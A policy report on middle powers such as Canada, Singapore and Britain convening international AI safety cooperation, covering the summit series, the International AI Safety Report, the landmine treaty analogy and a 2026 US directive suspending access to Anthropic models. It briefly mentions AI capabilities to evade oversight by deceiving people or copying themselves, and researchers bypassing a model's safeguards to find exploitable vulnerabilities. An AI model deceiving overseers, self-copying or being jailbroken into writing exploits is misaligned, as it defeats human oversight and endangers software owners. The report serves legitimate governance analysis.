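# Middle powers as conveners of AI safety cooperation after 2025

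## Middle powers, declarations and coordination: the background

Since early 2025, states that do not build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have hosted much of the international cooperation on AI safety. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Companies in the United States and China develop most frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The United States joined the first international declarations on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, then turned away from them under a new administration. France, India, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and several other countries continued to bring governments, companies and scientists together and shape what they agreed on, though the hosts had no power to compel any of them.

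People who follow these meetings disagree about what they achieve. Some think that regular contact builds institutions and shared methods that keep working after the meetings end and eventually change what governments and developers do. Others see a series of declarations (joint texts that state aims or principles but create no legal duty) with little substance.

### Which states are middle powers

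Diplomats and scholars have long used "middle power" for states that rank below the great powers but still have influence, though they have never agreed on which states qualify. Some rank states by economic and military strength. Others look at conduct, such as mediating and working through international organisations, and some governments claim the title themselves. These approaches can classify the same state differently. France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, so a military ranking puts them among the great powers, yet both are well behind the United States and China in AI development. Defining middle powers by conduct also makes the question of whether they are good conveners partly circular, because a state must already convene and mediate to count as one.

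Writers on AI have borrowed the term "middle power" and usually limit it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) adapts that usage, because wealth alone leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. The paper defines an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model's development, but has some leverage over how companies deploy models through its market, regional influence or rule-making.

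The researchers treat a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer, and remove it from the group, once a company headquartered there has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in a 2025 California law. France and Canada come closest. Mistral AI, based in France, and Cohere, based in Canada, both train and release general-purpose models, but on outside estimates neither had exceeded the threshold by 30 July 2026. The sample also includes the United Kingdom, India, South Korea, Singapore, Japan and the European Union. The researchers scored its members on economic weight, defence, diplomacy and other measures. The results ranged from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, with no gap between consecutive scores wider than 0.55, so there is no natural dividing line between the stronger middle powers and the weaker ones.

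From here on, this report defines a middle power more loosely, as a state with substantial diplomatic, scientific or economic weight that is neither the United States nor China. Which states qualify is a matter of judgement, and some readers will think India or the United Kingdom too large for the label. But the looser definition suits a question about hosting. If Mistral trained a model above the Californian threshold next year, France would drop out of the group that Schwab and colleagues study, but its position as a summit host dealing with Washington and Beijing would hardly change. The European Union is not a state, but it is included below because it signs declarations alongside its members.

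### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They resolved to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They also placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers of these models, but set no limits on what developers could build. In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers listed two more concrete results: a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and a new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models and studies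 their risks. Both still exist, though the institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the texts it produced. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a short declaration and, in an annex, said they aimed to link their safety institutes in a network. Ministers of 27 countries and the European Union adopted a longer statement the next day. Neither text lists China. The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories about which AI capabilities worried them. They named a system's ability to give meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and its ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying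 itself without permission. AI companies made separate voluntary commitments at the summit.

France, with India as co-host, then shifted the focus away from safety. It called its meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs, culture, energy and access for poorer countries. The version of the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 60 signatories, including China. The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on work. On safety, they praised the two earlier summits and noted the resulting voluntary commitments.

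The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris summit declaration. US vice-president JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). American officials also reportedly disliked the statement's language on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, according to Laura Caroli's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. By contrast, a UK government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. The UK government denied that it was following the US. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and some European officials told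 CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits. India still held the next one in February 2026, and it ended with a New Delhi Declaration.

### What a host controls

The three summits had different hosts and very different outcomes, which gives some idea of what a convener can do. The host chooses the agenda, and France used that choice to move safety from the centre of the programme to its margins. The host also chooses the guests. Britain capped its summit at 100 people representing 30 countries, according to CSIS, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. A large guest list brings attention and a claim to speak for the world, but it also means more governments have to accept the wording. Seoul's fairly exact language on dangerous capabilities and the broad Paris text are consistent with that trade-off but don't prove it, because France also wanted a different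 kind of summit and the US government had changed in between.

The host's third power is control over the draft, which it exercises mostly before delegates arrive. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that the EU's member governments began a written vote on the Paris statement on 5 February 2025 and had all endorsed it as a non-binding instrument by the evening of the 6th, four days before the summit opened. Europe's part in any bargaining over the text was over by then.

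None of this lets a host force anyone to sign, or force signatories to act afterwards. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still play the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out non-binding commitments, even when many companies and campaigners take part. A host can strongly influence the agenda and the negotiations, but it has no authority over the other governments and the companies that carry out the commitments. Schwab and colleagues point out that middle powers also cannot license or tax the developers that matter most, because these are foreign firms. Few middle powers have tried to bind them by law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

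### The International AI Safety Report

The "State of the Science" report promised at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025. According to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, the organisers were inspired by the UN's climate panel, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts. Bengio's team published a *First Key Update* on capabilities in October 2025 and a *Second Key Update* on safeguards and risk management in November.

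The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada. The United States is not among them; Bengio has said that it commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations, so a state can nominate an expert without accepting any of the findings. Britain contributes more substantially, since its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila. Other scientists do use the report, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) drew on it for its list of research proposals. The United Nations has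 since set up a separate scientific panel with a wider remit, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Five signs of lasting coordination

Lasting coordination is joint activity that continues after a meeting and changes what governments or developers do. It is harder to recognise than a declaration, partly because hosts describe almost every summit as a success. This reference uses the five signs below to distinguish the two. They are its own working tool, not an established measure, and no government has agreed to them.

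1. The activity repeats after its first year or under a new host. One government's enthusiasm can carry a single meeting, and elections or budgets often end it.
2. The participants have written down who does what by when. Without that, nobody can later show that a promise went unkept.
3. The activity has staff and money, so that the work does not depend on officials finding spare hours between summits.
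4. Someone outside checks the results. Governments and companies that mark their own work have reason to be generous.
5. Participants do something they would not otherwise have done.

The last of these matters most and is the hardest to establish. After a summit, a company may publish a safety policy it had already planned, and a host may time the launch of a new institute for its own meeting. Better evidence would be that participants acted differently from similar non-participants, or that a participant gave up something it wanted. The other four are easier to observe but can mislead. For example, the summit series continued through Paris while its subject changed from safety to adoption, so repetition is a weak sign on its own.

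The ministers' statement from Seoul was only partly fulfilled. Near its end, two neighbouring paragraphs have the same deadline, the summit in France. In one, the ministers looked forward to the final version of Bengio's report. In the other, they planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready to consider before the summit.

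On paper, the threshold plan does fairly well on the second sign. No single government took charge of it, but it has a task and a date, so a reader could tell in February 2025 whether proposals existed. However, the ministers assigned it no staff or budget and named nobody to check on progress. When the date came, the Paris signatories did not mention thresholds. Some officials or companies may well have kept working on them, but the joint plan and its deadline lapsed when the host changed.

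The report came out twelve days before the Paris summit opened. It clearly shows the first and third signs, because it had a chair, paid support from a British ministry and a team of writers, and has since gone into a second edition. It shows the fifth sign less clearly, because although Mila had announced that the report would inform the discussions in Paris, the statement that 60 signatories adopted there does not mention it.

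## The case that convening leads to lasting cooperation

People who defend convening can accept that the Paris statement changed little, because they expect the results to come later. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rivals will attend a meeting if they do not fear the host.
2. Experts can agree on technical matters before their governments agree on political ones.
3. Voluntary practice hardens into standards, and then into law.
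4. States that stayed away can later join an institution that already works.

Different people support different steps of the argument, and nobody quoted below has defended all four. Several of these people draw on a doctrine, mostly about trade and security, that Canada's prime minister set out in January 2026.

### Carney's "variable geometry"

In *Davos 2026*, Mark Carney (2026) told the World Economic Forum that great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that a middle power bargains from weakness when it negotiates alone with a much stronger state. He proposed "variable geometry", which he defined as "different coalitions for different issues based on common values and interests". Canada was already working with one group of countries on Ukraine's defence and another on critical minerals, and Carney said any willing country could take the same path.

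In his one sentence on AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies with the largest data centres). This concern is about dependence and has little to do with whether the models are safe.

David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, has done more to apply the doctrine to safety. In Global News' *Canada's UN ambassador says Carney's Davos speech is being implemented* (2026), he said Canada uses relationships "that work for specific issues" to advance causes including the safe adoption of AI. In May 2026 he invited Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, to Canada's UN mission for an event on how middle powers can encourage safe use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, based on a November 2026 interview with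 Lametti, lists issue-based coalitions as one of three tracks in Canadian AI policy.

It is less clear that such coalitions are meant to last. Global News recalled that two months before Davos, Carney had described them as built on shared interests "rather than shared institutions". In the Quincy Institute's *Will Carney's Davos Speech Help Build a Better International Order?* (2026), Lametti said that some might be temporary and others might become stable, depending partly on how the great powers behave. He has since pointed to the Mountains Group, seven mountainous countries that work together on human rights at the UN. Its work has become more prominent as Washington has stepped back from the subject. Diplomats can run a group like that alongside their other duties, but testing AI models takes specialists, computers and access to new models as companies release them, so it needs a budget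 every year. If a coalition had no institution, its members would have to provide that budget themselves.

Canada also hasn't limited its AI cooperation to middle powers. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition, and the Canadian government supported the idea, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Nobody made a binding commitment. Variable geometry allows for this because it lets a country join whichever group suits the issue. But since the doctrine is compatible with almost any coalition, it gives little guidance about which ones to build.

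### Smaller groups of states

Former British foreign secretary William Hague argued in Oxford in April 2026 (*The Future of Multilateralism*) that the United States, Russia and China are all now trying to revise the international order, so it falls to middle powers to keep international cooperation alive. He wants them to reform existing institutions, agree norms for new technologies and strengthen themselves at home. He also wants new "plurilateral" networks, which are agreements among a few states where a global one is out of reach.

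His examples work in two ways. Roughly two-thirds of the about 1,000 companies that make DNA to order are in nine countries, including the United States and China. If those nine required companies to screen for dangerous orders, they would cover most of the industry by themselves. In trade, 66 members of the World Trade Organization adopted an agreement on e-commerce in March 2026, after years of little progress among the full membership. Their rules may become the norm for others, even though these members do not control all e-commerce.

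A group of middle powers working on AI safety is in the same position as the 66 because it cannot cover most frontier development. On AI, Hague asks for shared norms about responsible behaviour and calls enforcement "virtually impossible" because other states would have no way to know if a government was running a forbidden programme.

Several writers want Britain to organise a group of middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help them do it. *Collaborative AI Governance*, from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, proposes that Britain and Canada jointly lead a coalition of "middle economies" to influence global AI standards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) calls Britain's G20 presidency a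 chance to lead on guardrails against loss of control over AI, and adds that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The two Chatham House articles are compatible if a middle-power group is a step towards a wider agreement, but somebody would then have to bring in the United States and China.

### Hosts that rivals do not fear

A third country can convene a meeting without requiring either the United States or China to accept the other's agenda and draft. Eileen Donahoe, a former US envoy for digital freedom, raised this possibility on 20 February 2026 at a session held during the New Delhi summit by AI Safety Connect, a group that organises meetings on frontier AI safety. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) has the transcript. Donahoe thought that "leading from the middle" might prove more powerful than people expected, because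 middle powers can pool resources and use their markets as leverage. She noted that Singapore has deep ties with both the United States and China, and asked its digital minister, Josephine Teo, whether it could help keep scientific and safety channels open.

Teo did not claim the role of mediator. She said that Singapore's companies and citizens rely on technology from elsewhere, and that small states do not always get to set the rules, though they still have some agency. Lametti thinks the UN is the best neutral ground. In The Canadian Press' *UN ambassador Lametti* (2026), he called it "perhaps the only institution" that can bring governments and the largest technology companies together on roughly equal footing.

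The early summits support a modest version of the claim. Britain is a close American ally, yet both the United States and China signed the declaration at Bletchley. So a host does not have to be neutral, provided that neither rival thinks attending will give the other an advantage. Both countries also sent delegations to the Paris summit, although of the two, only China signed the declaration there.

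Some people inside the AI companies may also welcome a different convener. At a June 2026 meeting in the British High Commission in Ottawa, a policy advocate just back from California said that some people working on frontier models wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" and doubted that the US government was a reliable, good-faith actor. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported the remark without naming the speaker, under the rules of the meeting. One person's account of private conversations is weak evidence of what most employees at these companies think. But if it is broadly right, a middle-power host could find willing experts even when the US government sends nobody.

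### Technical agreement before political agreement

Teo explained the second step most clearly. Before joining the digital ministry, she worked on expanding Singapore's airport, which had few runways and a growing number of large aircraft. An Airbus A380 disturbs the air so much on take-off that the next aircraft has to wait longer. A minister cannot guess how long, so researchers have to study the problem, then run tests and simulations, including in tropical thunderstorms. Countries also need compatible rules, because an airline would struggle if every airport required a different distance between aircraft.

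She wants AI policy to develop in the same order, from science to testing to standards that work across borders. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists agreed on in 2025, belongs to the first stage. Hague gives an example from the second stage: while governments make no progress towards a treaty, Britain's AI Security Institute is studying how to stop users from bypassing a model's safeguards.

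Technical cooperation could plausibly come before political agreement, because researchers from rival countries can agree that a test measures what it should without agreeing about export controls or Taiwan. Aviation is an awkward example, though, because the political agreement came first. Governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, and it set up the international body that still issues air safety standards. When experts worked out safe distances for the A380 decades later, they did so within that agreement. An airport can also refuse to let an aircraft take off, whereas most governments that want to test a frontier model have to ask a foreign company for access. Technical work may still make a later political agreement easier to reach, because negotiators would already have the tests and could focus on who must pass them.

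### From voluntary practice to law

Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defended the third step on the same New Delhi panel. The OECD first adopted its AI principles in 2019, and 50 countries now adhere to them. Cormann said its definition of an AI system has since influenced laws and policies, from the EU's AI Act to US executive orders. He hopes incident reporting will develop in a similar way. Companies and governments would first use a common format to share failures and near misses. This could later grow into an international centre that passes alerts between governments and AI labs, without penalising companies that report in good faith.

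According to the Ivey Business School's report on an AI governance workshop, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy described a progression from nonbinding principles to binding law. The OECD principles and a UNESCO recommendation that all 193 member countries endorsed came first. Binding texts came later: the EU's AI Act, which laws in Peru and Vietnam closely follow, and a Council of Europe treaty on AI that Canada signed in February 2025. He thinks the United States has largely given up leadership on norms, and that Canada, Australia and the EU's members can take its place.

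This step has the best documentary evidence, since anyone can compare the OECD's definition with the later laws. But a government gives up very little by copying a definition. The duties in the AI Act came from the EU, which, unlike a typical summit host, has a large market and the power to fine companies. Some of the influence also proved temporary. Rotenberg himself pointed out that the United States has rescinded the Biden-era executive orders.

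Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, to set up a regional AI safety network. But its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the New Delhi panel that standards, regulations and even laws would be only "strong on paper" if no agency could enforce them. He wants each country to build that capacity at home first and then share what it learns with its neighbours. On this view, a regional network can spread good practice, but each government still has to enforce its own rules.

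### Institutions that others can join later

The fourth step is partly a plan for a crisis. A March report from Chatham House (2026) argues that the political economy of AI makes international coordination "close to impossible" for now. It advises states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to push for global coordination afterwards. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) adds that a well-handled crisis could produce new institutions, better information-sharing and rapid response across borders. Ministers have little time to design an institution during an emergency. If several countries already had a small one with tested methods and known staff, other governments could join it instead of starting from nothing.

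An existing institution also gives middle powers an alternative to American ones. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that middle powers fall back on US frameworks when they have not built their own. Its example is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union even though suspicion of the United States has been growing quickly.

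Hague's historical example is the League of Nations, which the more effective United Nations later replaced. The example shows that cooperation can revive after a failure, but the United States never joined the League, so it doesn't show that absent powers eventually join what others have built. Instead, the United States helped design a replacement after the Second World War, which took over some of the League's functions and experience. If AI follows that pattern, today's middle-power meetings will leave behind trained people and tested methods, but the institutions themselves may disappear.

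### The Ottawa landmine treaty

The best-known case of middle powers leading without the United States is the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. In May 1996, talks under a UN convention on conventional weapons ended with tighter restrictions on mines but no ban. The talks worked by consensus, so a few reluctant governments could block a ban. Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa that October, and 50 governments took part while 24 more observed. At the close, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of them by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997.

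The organisers used every power of a host seen at the earlier AI summits, and also set a deadline. Governments chose whether to take part, but full participants had to endorse the aim of a ban on landmines. Austria wrote the draft. A core group that included Norway, Belgium and South Africa promoted it at a series of meetings, working closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. The final negotiation, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States made several demands there, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign the treaty, but 122 states signed it that December.

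More than 160 states have joined the treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years, and have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to less than half that in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behavior. China, India, Israel and South Korea have all announced limits on exporting antipersonnel mines, and the open trade in them has almost ended. In 2014 President Obama brought American policy into line with the treaty everywhere except Korea. It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused, because the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before anyone signed. The American policy was also fragile. Trump dropped it in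 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

The comparison with AI is weak in two main ways. Armies worldwide held mines, so a treaty could remove tens of millions of them without the United States, Russia or China. A similar agreement on frontier AI would leave out the countries where companies build most of the models. Mines also had limited military value, and most armies could give them up without losing much. Governments expect AI to bring them wealth as well as military strength, so they have much more to lose by accepting limits.

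Verification is a smaller difference than it first appears. Hague argues that arms agreements without tough inspection do harm, because honest states restrict themselves while others cheat. But the mine treaty has relied mainly on members' own annual reports, and most members have complied. This may have worked because cheating brought so little advantage.

Recent withdrawals from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines suggest that it depended heavily on the weapon's low military value. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and their governments decided that they might need the weapon. Ukraine, also a member, said in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a state leave during a war.

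Finland's record supports both sides of the argument. It stayed out of the mine ban treaty in 1997, then joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, as the fourth step predicts for a state that initially stays out. It later left when its security worsened. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway jointly launched a Call for Control of frontier AI. Norway hosted the Oslo negotiation of the mine ban treaty and remains a member.

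### What this view predicts for the end of 2026

None of these people promised results by December 2026, so the predictions here are inferences from their arguments. New law by then would be too much to expect, since the EU adopted its AI Act five years after the OECD principles first appeared, and only four years had passed since ChatGPT brought the subject to most ministers' attention. But the steps that come before law should have left some evidence by now.

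If rivals do cooperate through middle-power hosts, American and Chinese experts should be contributing to the same research or tests, as well as attending the same events. Each joint exercise should also reuse methods from the last. Teo's two goals for the 12 months after New Delhi were an updated Singapore Consensus and better testing tools. The update has appeared, but that was easy to predict because Singapore was already preparing it. Wider use of the tests would be stronger evidence of cooperation.

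Cormann said in February that 25 organisations in nine countries had described their risk management under the OECD's voluntary reporting framework. That number should also have grown by December, and at least one regulator or large customer should have begun to require such reports. At least one joint activity should have its own staff, a budget that outlasts a change of host, and a way for absent states to join. The landmine case also suggests looking at states and companies that never signed anything. If the norms are spreading, some of them should have begun to test, report or delay a release in ways that their own governments do not require.

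## The case that declarations change little without power behind them

Sceptics can accept most of those predictions and still doubt that convening matters much. A list of research priorities may reach a second edition, and more companies may fill in a questionnaire, while the developers of frontier models carry on as before. The sceptics disagree about the remedy. Critics of the technology industry want binding law instead of promises. A group of strategists wants middle powers to build capacity and bargaining power before they ask anyone to follow rules. The US government rejects global rules altogether because it expects them to slow innovation.

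### Promises that nobody can enforce

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected that closed-door talks ending in voluntary safeguards were not enough. Her objection applies even more to a summit because the White House, unlike a host in Seoul or New Delhi, had jurisdiction over those companies and could ask Congress for a law. Companies also tend to promise what they already do when they help write the commitments.

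Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, rather than states, are writing the rules of the AI era. If so, Carney's coalitions could strengthen their members' voice among governments and still have little influence on how companies build and release models.

The laws of middle powers give this objection some support. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI are in binding law. Coverage looks wide, because sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But the prohibitions restrict what people do with an AI system almost four times as often as what the system can do, so regulators usually have to wait for harm. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act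 on what they find.

The European Union has the best chance of binding foreign developers, because they want to sell there, but analysts disagree about whether its rules will change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph that a company can satisfy European rules with extra documents, such as risk assessments, and sell the identical model everywhere. European data protection law had more effect abroad because companies had to rebuild their data systems, and then had no reason to maintain a weaker version for other markets. Iradukunda argues that signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model and adapting a model to each market costs too much. Even on Christoph's argument, frontier models may be an exception if the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

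Conveners reply that they can influence developers without binding them, since voluntary practice may become standard. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner who thinks market expectations could then work much like regulation. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) gives a reason middle powers might run part of such a system. Nobody can fully see how an advanced model works, so governments have to rely on audits and certificates. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's capabilities or commitments, which leaves room for technically capable states to mediate and certify. The paper's cases include South Korea and Singapore.

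A certificate has force only if somebody refuses to deal with a company that lacks one. Demand for certificates from the United States and China would matter most, but when the heads of several AI companies called for slower frontier development in September 2026, President Trump indicated that he was not interested and Beijing rejected the idea (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Singer added that the science of verifying such a slowdown is still at an early stage, so a middle power that wanted to be the neutral inspector would first have to develop some of the methods.

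### Capacity before rules

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers have lost whatever chance they had to steer AI development in the United States and China. In a January 2026 essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that foreign rules worked best while AI was obscure, because mid-level officials could agree on technical provisions and companies would get used to them before politicians noticed. Governments now treat AI as a matter of national strategy, and Washington watches who regulates US companies. If the EU's code ever became a real burden, Leicht expects that a developer would ask the US administration for help and that Europeans would have to fear retaliation.

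Leicht has even less hope for international texts. Campaigners have called at the UN for "red lines" that AI must not cross, and some argue that a text setting these out would be useful once politicians begin to care. Leicht sees no way that any US government, including a Democratic one, would let other countries decide what it does on AI.

He also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. In their own countries, safety advocates ask governments to use scarce influence in Washington for the whole world's benefit, and so lose credibility on problems those governments could do something about. These include defence against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and the loss of workers' income to American AI companies. The United States could tax those companies and redistribute the money, but a middle power could not.

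Leicht mainly objects to attempts to control AI development from abroad, but he does see a use for summits. In *What AI Summits Are For*, he predicted that the New Delhi summit would not lead to international governance, but thought governments could use it to learn what was coming, improve their national strategies and strike deals over imports and industry. He also accepts that a middle power might influence AI development later, if it first became strong enough.

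Other writers who put capacity first disagree about how much to build. Leicht and Ball's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) calls for middle powers to lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, which does not require building a frontier model. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four approaches: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a joint effort in industrial AI, especially in hospitals, power grids and other critical services where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price.

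The most ambitious plan is a shared frontier model, for which Yoshua Bengio and others published a blueprint in November 2025. According to Uppsala University (2026), the reasoning is that a country that adopts foreign frontier systems depends on whichever state controls them, while a country that limits adoption may fall behind economically and militarily. "AI bridge powers" could avoid both outcomes by pooling computing power, energy, talent and data.

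In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that the project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. It would need about three million advanced Nvidia chips, which the US government could withhold. He thinks the richer democracies could afford it together but doubts that any treasury would agree. He also estimated that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion. According to Brookings, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

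Leicht prefers a cheaper bargain in which allies would host data centres for American AI companies, and the companies would guarantee them the same access to new models as the US market. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls Leicht's plans for integration with American labs a recipe for further capture. The dispute matters for safety because a country that depends on one company's models will find it harder to threaten to regulate that company. But even partial independence is difficult to achieve. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is building models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so remains exposed to American export law.

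### The June 2026 access directive

The capacity-first writers soon had a concrete example. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organisations working on cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect at once, and because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

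Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, while Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad.

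The order's legal basis was new. The law firm commentary *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) notes that Commerce had advised since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless it transferred technology or source code. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

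Allied governments had just seen that dealing with a developer gave them little protection against losing access. The EU had negotiated for weeks over Mythos, received an offer of access in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Such technical contributions are supposed to earn a middle power some influence, but the restrictions on foreign access also applied to safety institutes outside the United States.

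The US government, by contrast, got a response that no summit host could have demanded. Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government broader early access to future models and their safeguards for testing. This shows that legal power can change a company's behaviour quickly, but not that the power was used well. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique had not exposed any unusual danger, and the new filter blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

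A month before the order, Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that security fears, scarce computing power and US government involvement would make access to frontier models selective. But during the shutdown he told 80,000 Hours that Fable 5 was a "red herring" in the debate about equal access, since Americans had lost it too. He thought it mattered more that the order had alarmed allies and made export controls on models a realistic prospect. The exemption of 26 June did make access to Mythos 5 unequal, because selected American organisations could use the model to find weaknesses in their systems while organisations in allied countries had to wait.

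The directive is weaker evidence for any particular remedy. Data centres in Europe would not have kept Fable 5 running there. Leicht argues that American companies with contracts and equipment abroad would lobby for exemptions. That may work for ordinary commercial restrictions, but it is less convincing when the government believes a model is dangerous. A jointly owned frontier model would have kept running, but building one would have taken years of spending on the scale he describes.

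### Pax Silica and the competition for partners

Washington also offers middle powers benefits for working with it. Pax Silica covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and semiconductors to computing power and models, and can help members resist Chinese pressure. The EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France. The EU lost access to Mythos the same month, though there is no evidence here that one event caused the other. Still, a government worried about its supply of chips and models has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the country that controls both.

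A draft letter from the US State Department, which Reuters reported on 14 August, went further. According to Brookings, the draft tells governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both it and Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and its wording could also apply to an independent group of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, and the department declined to comment.

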